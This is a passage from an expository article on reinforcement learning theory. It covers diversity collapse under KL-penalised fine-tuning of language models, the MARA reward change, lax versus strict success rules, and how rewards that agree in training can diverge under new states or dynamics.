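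*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of diversity to the objective itself and says weak exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain it. When two answers earn exactly the same reward, the objective allows the loss but does not favour it. A model that always writes proof A has the same expected return as one that alternates between proofs A and B, and natural gradient ascent on that return would preserve both proofs. When the rewards differ slightly, the objective does favour dropping the answer with the lower reward.

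### Why a KL penalty may not preserve diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective can itself lack diversity. The optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so a correct answer that starts out fifteen times as common as another is still fifteen times as common at the optimum, whatever the weight of the penalty. The "forward" version of the penalty, which swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, leads to the same ratio.

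When rewards differ, the weight of the penalty decides which answer dominates. In one of their examples, a common answer earns 0.75 and a rarer one earns 1. The logarithms of their reference probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the two are equally likely in the optimum when

λ = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The common answer dominates above this weight and the rarer one below it. In simulations, the preference switched at a weight between 0.10 and 0.15, as predicted.

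GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on "1", which the original model already favoured.

The formula for the optimum explains a complete collapse only if the original model hardly ever answered "2". If the original model answered "1" 80% of the time, the optimum would still answer "2" 20% of the time. The winner-take-all process better explains collapse in such cases. The penalty should eventually restore the original ratio, but at the low weights in these runs it acts slowly, and training can end before it has much effect. Sampling noise could also make a run settle on "2", which would contradict the formula because the optimum never favours the rarer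 of two equally rewarded answers.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the collapse to the usual KL penalty, which it describes as forcing a policy onto a single likely solution. It reports that the chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts fell both with this penalty and without any. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the penalty has this narrowing effect when a model is too inflexible to match the target distribution. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either version of the penalty.

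Real language models may lie somewhere in between. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small KL weight drives collapse in models that cannot match the ideal target exactly. Suppose a model can learn either of two policies. The narrow one repeats a single answer that is always valid and has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the original model. The broad one gives varied answers, of which 98% are valid, and has a divergence of 0.7. The narrow policy's expected reward is 0.02 higher, but its KL penalty is 1.6λ larger, where λ is the KL weight. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective when λ is below 0.0125.

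A larger penalty weight preserves more diversity, but how much it reduces performance varies. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserved diversity but lowered training accuracy, and argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile only if the original model is already reasonably capable. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six weights with Dr. GRPO on a small Qwen model. At the highest weight, 0.3, the model had a diversity score of 0.93 on a task called PantryPlan, compared with 0.91 for the untrained model, and found a correct answer within eight attempts on 82.5% of problems. On another task, MathIR, the same weight cut this success rate to 20.7%, while a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training reached 81.6%.

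### Paying more for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a change to the reward, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It picks the good answer z that the reference policy gives most often and changes the reward of every other answer y above a quality threshold to

r(z) + λ [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

Rewards below the threshold stay the same. If the reference policy answers "1" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time, and λ is 0.01, the reward for "2" rises from 1 to 1.014. This increase is just enough to offset the reference policy's higher probability of answering "1", so the KL-regularised optimum gives both answers equally often.

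MARA makes the rewards unequal so that the answers tie once the penalty is included. Without the penalty, "2" would now be the only best answer. In the experiment with the two numbers, policies trained with MARA kept giving both answers, and in many runs they gave them about equally often while still learning the format.

The gains were smaller in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules for a fixed number of evaluations. MARA raised the average number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

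### Laxer rules for success

A designer can also add ties for the best policy by rewarding imperfect work. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simple model of policy learning. In each episode, a one-layer network called the student makes a series of left-or-right decisions about random inputs. A second network, the teacher, defines the correct decisions, but the student receives any reward only at the end of the episode. With 13 decisions per episode, the strictest rule requires all 13 to be correct, while laxer rules require only n.

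A perfect student earns the full reward under every rule, but lowering n made students learn faster at first and end up less accurate. Patel and colleagues explain that a lower n makes the rule easier to satisfy early on, but also rewards any wrong decisions made in successful episodes.

We can see the trade-off by calculating how much one correct decision raises the chance of a reward. The decision affects the reward only if exactly n − 1 of the other twelve are correct.

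| Student's accuracy per decision | Value of a correct decision, all 13 required | Value of a correct decision, 10 required |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.054 |
| 80% | 0.069 | 0.236 |
| 95% | 0.540 | 0.017 |
| 99% | 0.886 | 0.0002 |

At the start, each correct decision is worth about 220 times as much under the lax rule as under the strict rule. By the time the student is 95% accurate, each correct decision is worth about 31 times as much under the strict rule as under the lax rule, because the lax rule rewards good students nearly as much as perfect ones.

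Whether the lax rule makes other policies optimal depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that sees only the current input must get every decision right to be certain of a reward. An agent that could also count its decisions could get the first ten right, guess the last three, and still earn the full reward.

Penalising failed episodes leaves the best policy unchanged because every episode has the same length and a single final reward. In the model, a penalty helped students escape the slow early phase. But a larger penalty created a second, much less accurate stopping point, where students with random starting weights usually ended up. This happened partly because the model uses a simplified version of REINFORCE, whose average update depends on constants in the reward.

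Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in the video game Bossfight. They modified it so that the agent could only dodge projectiles and won by surviving for a fixed time. Some agents had four lives in training and others had one. When tested with one life, the agents trained with four lives did better early in training, but those trained with one life eventually overtook them. The network trained with one life also gave more weight to dodging projectiles. All the agents received an entropy bonus, which has more influence when mistakes have small consequences, so it may explain some of the difference.

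### States outside training

Some of the Bossfight agents faced a stricter rule in the test than in training. Other agents meet entirely new states. Skalse and colleagues call a transition reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a permitted starting state. Changing the reward for an unreachable transition does not affect the expected return of any policy in training.

Suppose every training episode in the corridor starts in the middle cell, and a locked gate keeps the agent out of the top cell. The designer can assign any rewards to the top cell without affecting training. When someone later opens the gate, what happens depends on what they deploy.

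The rewards in the top cell still have no effect on the trained policy after deployment. If the policy stores a separate score for every action in every cell, training never updated its scores for the top cell, so it acts there as it did before training. A neural network applies what it learned in the lower cells to the top cell and may go down, but the reward does not guarantee this.

If they instead use the stored reward to train a new agent in the open corridor, its values in the top cell matter as much as those in any other cell. A bonus of 5 for leaving at the top, which had no effect before, would now make the top exit best.

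Rewards that share a best policy can also come to have different best policies when the environment changes, even if all their transitions were reachable in the original environment. Suppose someone adds a fourth cell above the other three. A fixed policy that has learned to go down everywhere may well keep doing so under either of the original rewards. An agent retrained under the two-exit reward should leave at the top, because the top exit is worth 0.8 and walking down from the new top cell is worth only 0.729. An agent retrained under the goal-only reward should still walk down.

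### Equal rewards in training, different behaviour later

Policies that earn the same reward in training can earn different rewards once they are fixed and deployed. In the cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the mouse at one stage headed for the top-left corner wherever the cheese was. If every training episode had put the cheese in that corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese would have earned the same reward, and no scaling, shaping or redistribution of the reward could have separated the two policies. An episode with the cheese elsewhere would separate them. Elliott and colleagues' theory would favour the simpler corner policy, although they estimated its complexity in training with varied cheese positions.

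GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with creative questions had nearly equal training rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and scored its answers to separate test questions with another. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that uses the other sampled answers as a baseline.

| Training method | Score on the training reward | Score from the other reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 |
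| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 |

RLOO scored highest on the training reward, but both versions of MARA scored higher than RLOO on the other reward. The gap between RLOO and the second version of MARA is about twice its standard error, assuming the two errors are independent. The gap for the first version is too small to rule out chance. Because both the training reward and the policy change in this comparison, it does not show what several runs on one reward would do. Still, differences that a training score misses can appear under another judge, as they did here.

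### Using the reward again

Retraining in a new environment exposes differences that the old environment concealed. Next-state redistribution is the clearest case. In the earlier example, a move reached the intended cell with probability 0.8 and a neighbouring one with probability 0.2, and both outcomes earned 1. Suppose the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. A designer who wants the move to have an expected reward of m in the new environment, without changing its expected reward of 1 in the old one, can set

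reward for the intended cell = 3 − 2m

reward for the neighbouring cell = 8m − 7

With m = 100, these are −197 and 793, which average 1 under the old probabilities and 100 under the new ones. The same method works for any action whose transition probabilities change at all, because two different sets of probabilities give two independent equations. Rewards that are indistinguishable in the old environment can therefore make almost any such action best in the new one.

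Potential shaping is safe under new dynamics if the agent computes it from the actual next state. It can fail if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the old next state is then built into the reward. For example, in the goal-only corridor shaped with its optimal values, moves down earn 0 and moves up earn −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19. Suppose a designer stores these rewards by action name, then moves the agent to a corridor where the controls are reversed in the top and middle cells.

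The original reward, also stored by action, would still work, because it gives 1 for choosing "down" in the bottom cell and 0 otherwise. From the top cell, the best plan has a value of 0.81: choose "up" twice, which now moves the agent down to the bottom cell, and then choose "down".

Under the stored shaped reward, that plan earns −0.81 for the first move and −0.171 for the second. Choosing "down" in the top cell takes the agent out through the wrong exit and earns 0. Since no action earns more than 0, an optimal agent leaves by the wrong exit. The stored rewards include the old potential differences, which no longer cancel along the new paths. If the agent recomputes the shaping from the new successors, moving to the middle cell earns 0 again, leaving at the top earns −0.81, and the original plan is best.

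A designer who knows about the shaping can remove it before reusing the reward. An algorithm that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour may not be able to, because the shaped and unshaped rewards produce the same behaviour in the original corridor. Skalse and colleagues' general test for whether such ambiguity matters is whether every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. These two rewards fail that test for training an agent in the reversed corridor, and more demonstrations from the original corridor would not resolve the ambiguity.
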